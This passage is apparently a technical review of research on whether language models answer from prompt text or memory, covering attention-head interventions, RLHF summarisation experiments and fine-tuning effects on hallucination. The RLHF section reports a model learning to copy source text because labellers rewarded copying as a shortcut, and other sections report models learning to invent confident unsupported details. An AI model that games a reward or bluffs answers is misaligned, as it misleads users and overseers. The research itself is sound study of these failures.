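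The experiment used 450 questions from PopQA, a dataset mostly about films, books and people. Jeripity Venkata split the questions equally among obscure, moderately popular and popular subjects, based on Wikipedia page views, and wrote a false sentence for each question. One said that David Nutter directed the film *Supercock*, when in fact Gus Trikonis did. Five models answered the questions under several conditions, for a total of 9,970 calls. The table shows the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

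| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The instruction had the largest effect. The last column covers 100 of the questions. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the sentence essentially every time on those questions. A different scoring rule makes the effect look even larger for some models. The breakdown by popularity implies that Claude followed the sentence on 5 of the 100 questions, which is 7.6% only if 34 undecided answers are excluded.

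Undecided answers also account for much of DeepSeek's drop in the middle column. It gave neither answer 25.5% of the time in that condition, and about 72% of its remaining answers followed the sentence.

In the middle column, the model's own answer appeared in an earlier turn of the conversation. Jeripity Venkata also tried a shortcut, telling the model in a single message what it had previously answered. GPT-5.5 then followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time, almost as often as when it saw the sentence alone. An experimenter who uses the shortcut could easily conclude that earlier answers don't matter.

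Popular facts were harder to override. After giving its own answer, Claude followed the false sentence on 95.3% of obscure questions but 71.7% of popular ones. For Llama the figures were 84.6% and 53.8%, while Gemini hardly changed. In a regression on log page views, each roughly 2.7-fold increase in views reduced the odds of following the false sentence by 31–40%. Yu and colleagues had found the same pattern in older models, which gave a country's real capital more often when the country appeared more often in the pretraining text. Larger models also relied more on memory in their experiments and in those of Longpre and colleagues.

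Jeripity Venkata did not vary the coherence of the false sentences, so the claim about document quality rests on the earlier experiments. Some of the sentences were implausible, such as one naming Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Llama sometimes did not follow such sentences even when they appeared alone.

An instruction to use memory doesn't work on every model. When Jin and colleagues gave one to GPT-2 XL, the share of its answers that came from memory fell from 59.2% to 12.5%. GPT-2 XL had only been pretrained, whereas all five of Jeripity Venkata's models were instruction-tuned. The effect of a prompt's wording can therefore depend on a model's training.

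### Context heads and memory heads

To find the attention heads behind the choice, Yu and colleagues used the fact that each head's output adds something to the final logits. For each head h they calculated

$$\Delta_h = \text{logit}_h(\text{context answer}) - \text{logit}_h(\text{memorised answer})$$

where logit_h is the amount that the head adds to an answer's score. Context heads have a consistently positive Δ and memory heads a consistently negative one. They calculated this for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b, an open pretrained model, on 200 prompts about capital cities.

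They then multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7, so that it counted against the memorised answer. Across all their prompts, answers from the context rose from 26% to 86.2%, and answers from memory fell from 43% to 4%. Amplifying the same head had a smaller effect, raising answers from memory only to 50%. On a dataset of more varied facts, the same intervention reduced both kinds of answer and produced more invalid ones. The head's weights mostly promoted geographical words, so the head seems to help recall places rather than act as a general switch between sources.

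Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found heads that favour memory in a different way. Their prompts asked the model to redefine a fact, for example by stating that Google developed the iPhone and then repeating the sentence up to the company's name. GPT-2 small completed these prompts with the false answer 96% of the time. The two heads that did most to support "Apple" attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, rather than attending mainly to "iPhone" and extracting the company from there.

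When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share of true answers in GPT-2 rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. A model can therefore return to its memorised answer when copying is suppressed, even if recall is no stronger.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found limits to this result when they replicated it in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. Without the false statement, GPT-2 ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts, so it was unclear whether the model had memorised the facts in the rest. After filtering the prompts properly, the team reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia, but the heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B. Turning the repeated sentence into a question also lowered the logit of the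 false answer, probably because the model could no longer complete a sentence it had just read.

Jin and colleagues used a form of patching to measure each attention head's causal effect. They replaced the false capital in the prompt with an unknown token, then substituted the head's output on this corrupted prompt into the run on the original. The head's score was the resulting change in the gap between the remembered answer and the one in the prompt. Across eight models, switching off the heads that worked against memory raised the average rate of answering from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. Switching off those that worked against the context raised the average rate of answering from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

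The heads were found using questions about capital cities, but they also affected answers to questions about languages, countries and continents, though often less. In GPT-2 XL, the intervention raised the share of answers from memory from 59.2% to 97.9% for questions about capitals, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% for questions about countries.

Another of their experiments suggests why a supporting passage helps memory so much. When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement of the capital, GPT-2 XL gave the answer that agreed with its memory 97.6% of the time. Jin and colleagues blocked attention to different parts of the prompt and found that the model was copying this answer from the true statement instead of recalling it.

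The division into context heads and memory heads is a simplification. *Rewired or Gated?* credits Li and colleagues (2025) with showing that the most influential heads often do both jobs, and uses an index to describe the mixture:

$$S = \frac{c - m}{|c| + |m|}$$

Here c is the head's pull towards the context's answer and m is its pull towards the memorised one. A pure context head scores +1 and a pure memory head scores −1. A head with c = 0.6 and m = 0.4 scores 0.2, and switching it off would remove a good deal of support for both answers. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that the heads they switched off may have other functions the model needs.

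### A direction between the two sources

Experimenters can also change the vector to which all the heads contribute, rather than individual heads. Minder and colleagues (2025), cited by Gupta and Gupta, found a direction in this vector space that controls whether a model uses context or memory. They found it in a model fine-tuned for the task, but it also worked in models without that fine-tuning.

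Gupta and Gupta estimated such a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by averaging the vectors at the last token of the prompt:

$$d = \bar{x}_{\text{context}} - \bar{x}_{\text{memory}}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha d$$

The first average is over prompts where the model followed the context, and the second is over prompts where it answered from memory. The number α sets how far to move the vector x. Adding the direction at layer 21 of 28 gave a context-following rate of 56.9%, compared with 46.0% for a random direction of the same length. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the rates were 43.4% and 33.7%. The model's answers without a passage changed little, which suggests that the direction affects which source the model uses more than it affects the memorised facts. The gain of about 10 points is far smaller than Yu and colleagues' gain from a single head, but the two experiments used different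 models, questions and scoring rules.

### How a small change flips the answer

In the earlier example, the passage names Lyon as the capital of France. The parts of the model might make these contributions to the two logits (the numbers are invented).

| Source | Added to "Lyon" | Added to "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Context heads | 3.2 | 0 |
| Memory head | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Heads that suppress copying | −0.8 | 0 |
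| Feed-forward layers | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.8 | 2.5 |

If all other tokens have negligible probability, the probability of "Lyon" is

$$p(\text{Lyon}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2.8 - 2.5)}} \approx 0.57$$

Suppose the suppressing heads now contribute −1.4 instead of −0.8. The total for "Lyon" drops to 2.2 and its probability to 0.43. If the software always picks the most probable token, the answer changes from "Lyon" to "Paris", although the context heads contribute exactly as much as before.

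The larger interventions work the same way. Multiplying the memory head by −0.7, as Yu and colleagues did, would raise the probability of "Lyon" to about 0.94. Multiplying the suppressing contribution by five, following Ortu and colleagues, would lower it to about 0.05. In a real model the effects don't add up as neatly, because later layers respond to changes in earlier ones.

A small change affects a test score more when the context's answer and the memorised one are nearly tied on many questions. Suppose the context's answer leads by amounts spread evenly from −1 to 3 across the questions. The model follows the context on 75% of them, and lowering every lead by 0.6 reduces this to 60%. If a more convincing passage had put all the leads between 2 and 6, the same change would have left the score at 100%.

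### Comparing models under the same wording

This makes it easy to mistake a difference in wording for a difference in training. *Rewired or Gated?* compares the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B with its instruction-tuned version. Given a single false sentence, the pretrained model followed it 67.5% of the time and the tuned model 26.3%. Given a coherent passage containing the same false fact, they followed it 98.3% and 95.4% of the time. Tuning therefore appears to reduce context-following by 41 points with the single sentence but only 3 with the passage. Comparing the pretrained model's single-sentence score with the tuned model's passage score would wrongly suggest that tuning had raised context-following by 28 points.

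Using the same passage for both models removes that error, but if nearly every model follows the passage, the test can miss a real change. The 3-point gap could mean that tuning hardly affected how the model weighs coherent evidence, or that tuning shifted the balance towards memory but the passage was persuasive enough that the model still followed it on most questions.

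## What happened when models were trained on human-written summaries?

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) compared a pretrained GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to several fine-tuned versions of it on the same texts. One version, trained on human feedback, copied most of its summaries from the source. The same feedback training produced far less copying in a model that had first been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which might suggest that SFT had erased something.

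The TL;DR dataset pairs Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters, and CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with the highlights that the news sites published beside them. The researchers cut each text to 500 tokens, added the cue "TL;DR:" and let the model write up to 75 tokens.

The study compared four models: the pretrained model, a supervised model given one pass of SFT over the human-written summaries, and two models trained by reinforcement learning, one starting from the pretrained model and the other from the supervised model. The reward model learned from about 60,000 choices in which hired labellers picked the best of four summaries. Labelling continued during training, so the labellers also judged summaries from the model as it changed.

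| Model | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Sentences copied, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| Supervised | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 3.1% | 16.4% |
| Reinforcement learning from the pretrained model | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 71% | 97.5% |
| Reinforcement learning after SFT | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 6% | 30.4% |

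"Accurate" here means faithful, as judged by the researchers themselves. The copying rates are the share of summary sentences that appear whole in the source, calculated from figures in OpenAI's 2019 post announcing the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*.

The pretrained model was accurate on only 6 of 30 texts in each dataset and rarely copied a whole sentence, so it had little faithful copying to lose. The supervised model was accurate on 8 of 30 Reddit posts and 19 of 30 news articles, and on news it also copied about twice as often. With so few texts, the difference on Reddit could easily be chance, but the difference on news probably isn't. So these results show no sign that SFT made the model less accurate. However, the pretrained model's prompt was poor and had no example of a good summary, so the model might have done better with one.

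Reinforcement learning turned the pretrained model into a copier but only about doubled the copying of the supervised model. Summaries that copied more were more accurate, because a sentence copied whole from an article usually stays true. The supervised models paraphrased more, and they often swapped names or merged sentences that didn't belong together. One article reported that an overnight stop in China by the solar plane Solar Impulse 2 had stretched to two and a half weeks. The copying model reproduced that passage, while the pretrained model wrote that bad weather had grounded the plane for two weeks.

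The copying model began 28.3% of its summaries of Reddit posts with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". The pretrained model also skipped greetings, so the copying model may not have learned to do this from reinforcement learning.

### Why the labellers rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues say training reinforced copying because they told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and the pretrained model was accurate when it copied.

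The other reason is that the labellers favoured copied text. They preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, and they liked the first three sentences of the text even better. The researchers disagreed, finding the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Copied sentences are quick to check, and OpenAI suspected that labellers saved time by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

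### Did SFT leave too little copying to amplify?

The simplest explanation for the gap between the two reinforcement learning runs is that SFT had made copying too rare for training to build on. A formula in the paper makes it possible to test this. During reinforcement learning, a summary y of a text x earned

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here r is the predicted reward, π is the model in training and ρ is a fixed reference model, normally the one that training started from. The second term penalises π for drifting away from ρ, and β sets the size of the penalty. The model that earns the highest average R satisfies

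$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Now treat copying as a yes-or-no choice, and let Δ be the extra reward for copying. Dividing the formula for copying by the formula for not copying gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1 - p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1 - p_{\text{old}}} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

where p is the probability of copying. Ideal training multiplies the odds of copying by a factor that depends on the reward and the penalty, but not on the starting rate. The run from the pretrained model reveals this factor, and applying it to the supervised model predicts how much that model should have copied.

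| | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of copying, pretrained model | 0.038 | 0.091 |
| Odds after reinforcement learning | 2.45 | 39 |
| Factor | 64 | 431 |
| Odds of copying, supervised model | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Predicted odds after reinforcement learning | 2.04 | 84.5 |
| Predicted copying | 67% | 99% |
| Observed copying | 6% | 30.4% |

On Reddit the two models copied almost equally often before reinforcement learning, and on news the supervised model copied more. The supervised model's odds of copying rose only by a factor of about 2 on both datasets, so the starting rate can't be the cause.

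The formula also implies that the reward had to favour copying only slightly. On Reddit β was 0.03, so a factor of 64 needs an extra reward of 0.03 × ln 64, or about 0.12. The rewards of the pretrained model's summaries have a standard deviation of 1 on this scale. After SFT, the extra reward needed is only 0.02.

This calculation is rough because the formula applies to whole summaries while the copying rates are for sentences, and because the researchers' models stopped well short of the ideal result on a simpler task. But these approximations apply to both runs, and they would have to affect one far more than the other to turn a factor of 64 into a factor of 2.

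The two runs may have had different rewards because each collected labels on its own model's summaries. If labellers mostly saw four paraphrases from the supervised model, they had few chances to choose a copy, and the reward model had few examples showing that they liked copies. In the other run, more copying would have led to more labels in favour of copying. This explanation fits the finding that training only on labels for the original pretrained model's summaries produced a model that often wrote inaccurate summaries.

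The reference model may also have mattered. Ziegler and colleagues don't specify which one they used for the run that started from the supervised model. If it was the pretrained model, the formula predicts the same copying as in the other run, 71% and 97.5%. If it was the supervised model, the formula predicts 67% and 99%. Neither prediction fits the results if copying is treated as a single yes-or-no choice. But SFT could have made particular copies much less likely, such as the long runs of sentences that labellers liked, while hardly changing how often the model copied sentences overall.

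These are hypotheses. Exchanging the reward models between the two runs would help to separate them.

### Less copying with better labels

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the work with larger models and more careful labelling. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. In the 2019 experiment, labellers and researchers had agreed less than half the time, but they were choosing among four summaries rather than two.

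A summary's copying score is the length of the longest sequence of word pairs it shares, in order, with its source, divided by the number of word pairs in the summary. The score also captures partial copying. On Reddit posts, the pretrained models scored between 61% and 76%, and the models fine-tuned on human-written summaries scored between 48% and 49%. Models further trained with reinforcement learning scored 46% and 53%.

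So SFT reduced copying by this measure. The experiment also shows that less copying needn't mean less accuracy. Labellers rated the models trained on feedback as more accurate than the supervised ones, even though the larger feedback model (6.7 billion parameters) copied slightly less than the supervised model of the same size. Copying only weakly predicted the labellers' choices. Given two supervised summaries, they chose the one that copied more 56–58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

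It helps to measure accuracy and coverage separately, because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. In one Reddit post, a woman had forgotten to give one boss the schedule from her other job, and so got no shifts that week. The pretrained model wrote only that she had messed up and didn't know what to do. Labellers gave this summary 7 out of 7 for accuracy but 3 for coverage. The supervised model wrote that she had been scheduled for the wrong week, and got 5 for accuracy.

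Stiennon and colleagues also found evidence that partly justifies the labellers who had preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. They looked at 20 news articles for which their own labellers strongly preferred the first three sentences to the published highlights. In 10 of these, the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article, which a labeller who had only the article could reasonably treat as made up.

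### How a written answer can teach an unsupported statement

Maynez and colleagues give an example of a target that contains something the source doesn't support. A BBC article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. It says the current mayor will step down "next year" but doesn't give the year of the election. The human-written summary calls it the 2016 election.

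Suppose the target is "Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election", with one token per word. The probabilities below are invented.

| Target token | Does the article support it? | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith | yes | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| will | yes | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| contest | yes, in other words | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| the | yes | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 2016 | no | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| London | yes | 0.85 | 0.16 |
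| mayoral | yes | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| election | yes | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The one unsupported token, "2016", accounts for about half of the total loss of 5.9. Training also raises its logit the most, because each step raises a target token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.95 for "2016" and 0.20 for "Goldsmith".

The same step lowers the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the model gave "London" a probability of 0.80 after "contest the", which would have led to the faithful phrase "the London mayoral election". Because the target has "2016" in that position, training lowers the logit of "London" and makes the faithful wording less likely. If the target had left out the year, training would have made that wording more likely.

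"Contest" has the second-highest loss, although "enter" would have been just as good. Stiennon and colleagues make the general point that the loss doesn't distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless choice between synonyms.

A model can lower its loss on "2016" by recalling the election year, or by learning that sentences like this one usually contain a year and filling in a plausible one. On a new article, recall may give a true detail that the article doesn't support, while a guess is likely to be both unsupported and false. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) found that models fine-tuned on summaries with unsupported details added incorrect dates to their own summaries. A fine-tuned GPT model in the work of Maynez and colleagues produced both true and false unsupported details in one sentence. It correctly wrote "2016" but invented a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin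 who wanted to be Labour's candidate.

### How common unsupported details are

Unsupported statements are very common in the human-written summaries of some datasets. Maynez and colleagues studied XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles in which the target summary is the journalist's introductory sentence. This sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Three annotators marked unsupported words in the summaries of 500 articles, and the researchers counted a summary only if all three had marked at least one word. Even by this strict standard, 76.9% of the human-written summaries had unsupported content. In 73.1% the writer had added something from outside the article, and in 7.4% the writer had misrepresented something in it.

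The four models trained on XSum and assessed in the same way were unfaithful to the article about as often as the journalists were, in 73.1% to 79.3% of summaries. But the models misrepresented the article more than twice as often, in 17–20% of summaries. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but over 90% of the models' additions were false. The models had learned to add details without having the journalists' knowledge. Pretraining helped somewhat. A model that started from pretrained weights was faithful in 26.9% of summaries, compared with 20.7% for a similar model that started from random weights.

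*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) tested whether unsupported details in the training summaries cause models to produce them, which similar rates in the targets and outputs don't prove. It divided XSum into about 50,000 clean examples and 150,000 noisy ones, whose summaries name something absent from the article, such as a person or place. It then mixed them in different proportions while keeping the size of the training set fixed. As the share of noisy examples rose, the models produced fewer factually correct names. Their scores on ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with the human-written summary, went up, so a developer choosing by ROUGE would have picked a less factual model.

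The same pattern appears outside news. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) found information that was not in the chart in 20 of 50 human-written descriptions and in 18 of 50 descriptions by a fine-tuned model. *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023) warns that models can amplify such errors, and proposes a training objective that lets a model reject unsupported parts of a target summary.

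Bad examples are hard to remove. One method, loss truncation, drops the training examples with the highest loss, on the assumption that unsupported details are hard to predict. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* found that this reduced the problem but left many unsupported names, because noisy examples don't always have a higher loss than clean ones. In the election example, a model that already associates the contest with 2016 may predict the year easily, so the example would pass the filter.

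Filtering also throws away data. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) found that this loss hurt performance on smaller or noisier datasets. The paper instead rewrote unsupported sentences to match the source. For summaries of hospital stays, models trained on the rewritten references were much more faithful than models trained on the original or filtered ones.

### Facts the model does not know

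A target can also contain a fact the model never learned. This can affect faithfulness, depending on whether the prompt supplies the fact. The table shows what SFT rewards in each case.

| | The model knows the fact | The model does not know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied text contains it | copying or recall | copying |
| The supplied text does not contain it | recall | guessing |

When a question comes with no text, a model's answer can be factually wrong but not unfaithful to a source.

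*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Lin and colleagues (not the team that studied retrieval heads) that may show the effect of rewarding guesses. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one model on text from a pretrained model and another on text from a version of that pretrained model that could look up documents. The second fine-tuned model was less factual, possibly because the documents added new facts to its training targets.

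In a 2023 talk, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman attributed false answers largely to guessing and argued that training models to imitate written answers is not enough to prevent them. The person who writes a target answer can't see what the model knows. If the model doesn't know the fact, the example trains it to answer confidently without that knowledge. The Decoder reported that Schulman distinguished such wrong guesses from pattern completion, where a model fails to express its doubts or continues an earlier mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) wrote that he had been puzzled why reinforcement learning should beat learning from demonstrations, and discussed Schulman's conjecture.

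Gekhman and colleagues tested it on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, using short questions without any supporting text. To establish which facts the model could already recall, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different sets of examples in the prompts. They labelled a fact unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

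The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them, and they had done almost no harm. The harm came with further training. With an equal mixture, accuracy on the test questions fell from 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes. A simple equation fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

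Here k is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and u is the same share for unknown examples. If half of the training set is unknown examples, learning all of them lowers the score by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points.

Training only on unknown facts did much more damage. Accuracy on questions the original model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. With a training set of well-known facts, accuracy stayed above 98%. The supervised summarisers of 2019 made only one pass through their data, so this kind of damage had much less time to build up.

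Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" stopped the decline in accuracy. The model then answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% for ordinary SFT at its best.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that fine-tuning on lesser-known facts can reduce a model's accuracy even if the model saw those facts in pretraining. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on either the better-known or the lesser-known half of several question sets, using only true answers. The models trained on better-known facts scored 4 to 7 points higher on new questions, depending on the question set.

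Their explanation is that a model can answer a question about someone's occupation either by using what it has stored about that person or by ignoring the name and giving a common occupation, such as "actor". If the stored fact is weak, SFT strengthens the tendency to ignore the name. They proved that this can happen in a one-layer transformer through attention alone, with the model attending too little to the name and too much to the words that specify the kind of answer. The fact remains in the weights, but the model doesn't use it. Well-stored facts are harder to suppress.

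### Forgetting and how to prevent it

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, propose that the main problem is interference between new facts and old ones. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts the models had known well before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these rose to 93% as the models learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as they learned the new facts. When the models were trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also found that fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly damaged what a model knew about others, and that mixing old facts into the training data only partly prevented this.

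To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had realistic names such as "Bergadena", built from parts of real place names, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Training on a million new facts with realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, but random identifiers never reduced it by more than 4 points.

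They then made names that were partly random, and measured how closely the original model's vectors for the invented places resembled its vectors for real cities. With 10,000 new facts, the results were:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
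| Realistic, with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

On this account, facts share one store, and learning a new fact changes the model's answers for similar subjects. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two places have similar vectors. The theory predicts the order of the rows in the table but not the sizes of the drops.

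This is evidence against the idea that SFT simply teaches a general habit of guessing. Both kinds of name required the model to give answers it didn't know, so a general habit should have done equal damage. But a model might learn to guess only about names that look like the ones in its training data, which would produce a similar pattern. The test also measured only facts the model used to know. Schulman was concerned about questions whose answers a model has never known, and a model could learn to bluff on those without forgetting anything.

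Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the forgetting with self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as a teacher. They then trained on all the facts with the loss

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D(\text{teacher}, \text{student})$$

where D measures how far the student's probabilities for each token in the training examples have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets how much this counts. The student can still learn new answers, but it is costly to change its other predictions along the way. Forgetting fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes to the weights themselves didn't work nearly as well.

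If the model doesn't need to learn new facts, a simpler remedy is to train only its attention layers. In a test of this, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and it kept 93.1% accuracy on the old ones. Training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training everything, which fits the evidence that feed-forward layers store many of a model's facts. The result fits less well with Ghosal and colleagues' proposal that attention causes the harm, although their theory mainly concerns weakly stored facts and this test used well-known ones.

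The researchers also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction-tuning dataset. With ordinary SFT, the model's accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak and 2.6 points below where it started. Accuracy ended 3.1 points above the starting level with self-distillation and 4.3 points above it with attention-only training. A judge model preferred the self-distilled model's answers 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary SFT, 47.2% for attention-only training and 38.8% for the original model. The factual questions came without documents, so the accuracy gains are in recall from memory, and a model that recalls more could still ignore a text that contradicts what it remembers.

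## Do instruction-tuned models use their prompts less faithfully than pretrained ones?

Instruction-tuned models usually score somewhat lower than their pretrained versions on tests of how well they use the prompt. Many of the gaps are only a few points, and their size depends heavily on the prompt format and scoring method. Developers of open models often release both versions, so researchers can test both on the same documents and questions. In one such comparison, the tuned models scored lower partly because they followed an instruction that the pretrained models mostly ignored.

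### Finding a planted sentence

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, ran the needle-in-a-haystack test on eight pairs of models from five families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They chose this test because it depends little on following instructions, which pretrained models do poorly. They tested each model 400 times, hiding the sentence about the sandwich in Dolores Park at 20 depths in texts of 20 lengths. They also supplied the opening words of the answer, so even a pretrained model only had to complete a sentence.

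The score is recall, the share of the answer's keywords that appear in the model's output. If the keywords were "eat", "sandwich", "Dolores" and "Park", an output about eating a sandwich on the beach would score 50%. Each tuned model was tested with and without its chat template.

| | Pretrained | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight pairs | 98.0% | 94.9% | 98.8% |
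| Pair with the largest fall | 100% | 84.7% | 99.3% |
| Pair with the largest rise | 86.9% | 95.6% | 98.2% |

With the template, the tuned model had lower recall than its pretrained counterpart in six of the eight pairs and higher recall in the other two. Four of the six drops were smaller than 6 points. Removing the template raised recall in all eight tuned models, and their average was then slightly higher than that of the pretrained models.

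The weights are the same with and without the template, so tuning can't have removed the ability to find the sentence. But the loss still matters because people normally use chat models with the template. The loss also grew when the tuned models had to begin the answer themselves, with average recall under the template falling to 92.5% and the weakest model's to 72.0%.

### Where the attention goes

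The template marks the document and question as the user's text and the opening words of the answer as the assistant's. Wang and colleagues picked one middle-layer attention head, the one that attended most to the user's text, and measured how much attention it gave each part when the model produced the next token. In every model, adding the template moved attention away from the user's text and towards the assistant's.

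This shift doesn't always cause errors. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 found every needle in texts shorter than 4,000 tokens, although their attention shifted in those texts too.

To test whether the shift contributes to the errors, the researchers reversed part of it. If a(t) is the attention weight on token t, they changed it to

$$a'(t) = \begin{cases} a(t)/Z & \text{if } t \text{ is in the user's text} \\ \alpha\, a(t)/Z & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

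where α is between 0 and 1 and Z makes the new weights add up to 1. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the user's text and 40% to everything else. With α = 0.5, the 40% shrinks to 20%, and after rescaling the user's text gets 60/80, or 75%.

They applied this to one head in each layer of two Llama 2 chat models. Besides the needle test, they used QuAC, a set of open-ended questions about a passage, and DROP, whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic with details from a passage.

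| Test | Model | With template | With template and steering | Without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Needle | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 92.1 | 93.8 | 95.8 |
| QuAC | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.2 | 22.2 | not tested |
| QuAC | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 18.6 | 19.0 | not tested |
| DROP | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.2 | 44.2 | not tested |
| DROP | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 46.2 | 45.8 | not tested |

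In the larger model, steering recovered a little under half of the drop the template had caused on the needle test. This may be a slight overestimate, because the researchers picked the value of α that worked best on that test. The changes on the other two tests were tiny. Attention to the user's text therefore seems to explain part of the template's effect, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain all of it.

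### Answering from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents, puts the best matches in the prompt and has the model answer from them. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, compared four pairs of models on this task. They used two sets of questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and up to ten passages from Wikipedia. The prompt told the model to extract the answer from the passages, or to reply "NO-RES" if none of them contained it. A reply counted as correct if it included an accepted answer. With ten passages, accuracy on TriviaQA was:

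| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, without template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63.9% | 49.0% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.1% | 58.6% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.9% | 60.6% | 58.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 48.2% | 39.3% | has no template |

In one example, the question was who played the Penguin in the *Batman* television series. A passage about the film *Batman Returns* mentioned both Danny DeVito, who played him in the film, and Burgess Meredith, who played him on television. The pretrained Llama 2 answered "Burgess Meredith", and the chat version with its template answered "Danny DeVito".

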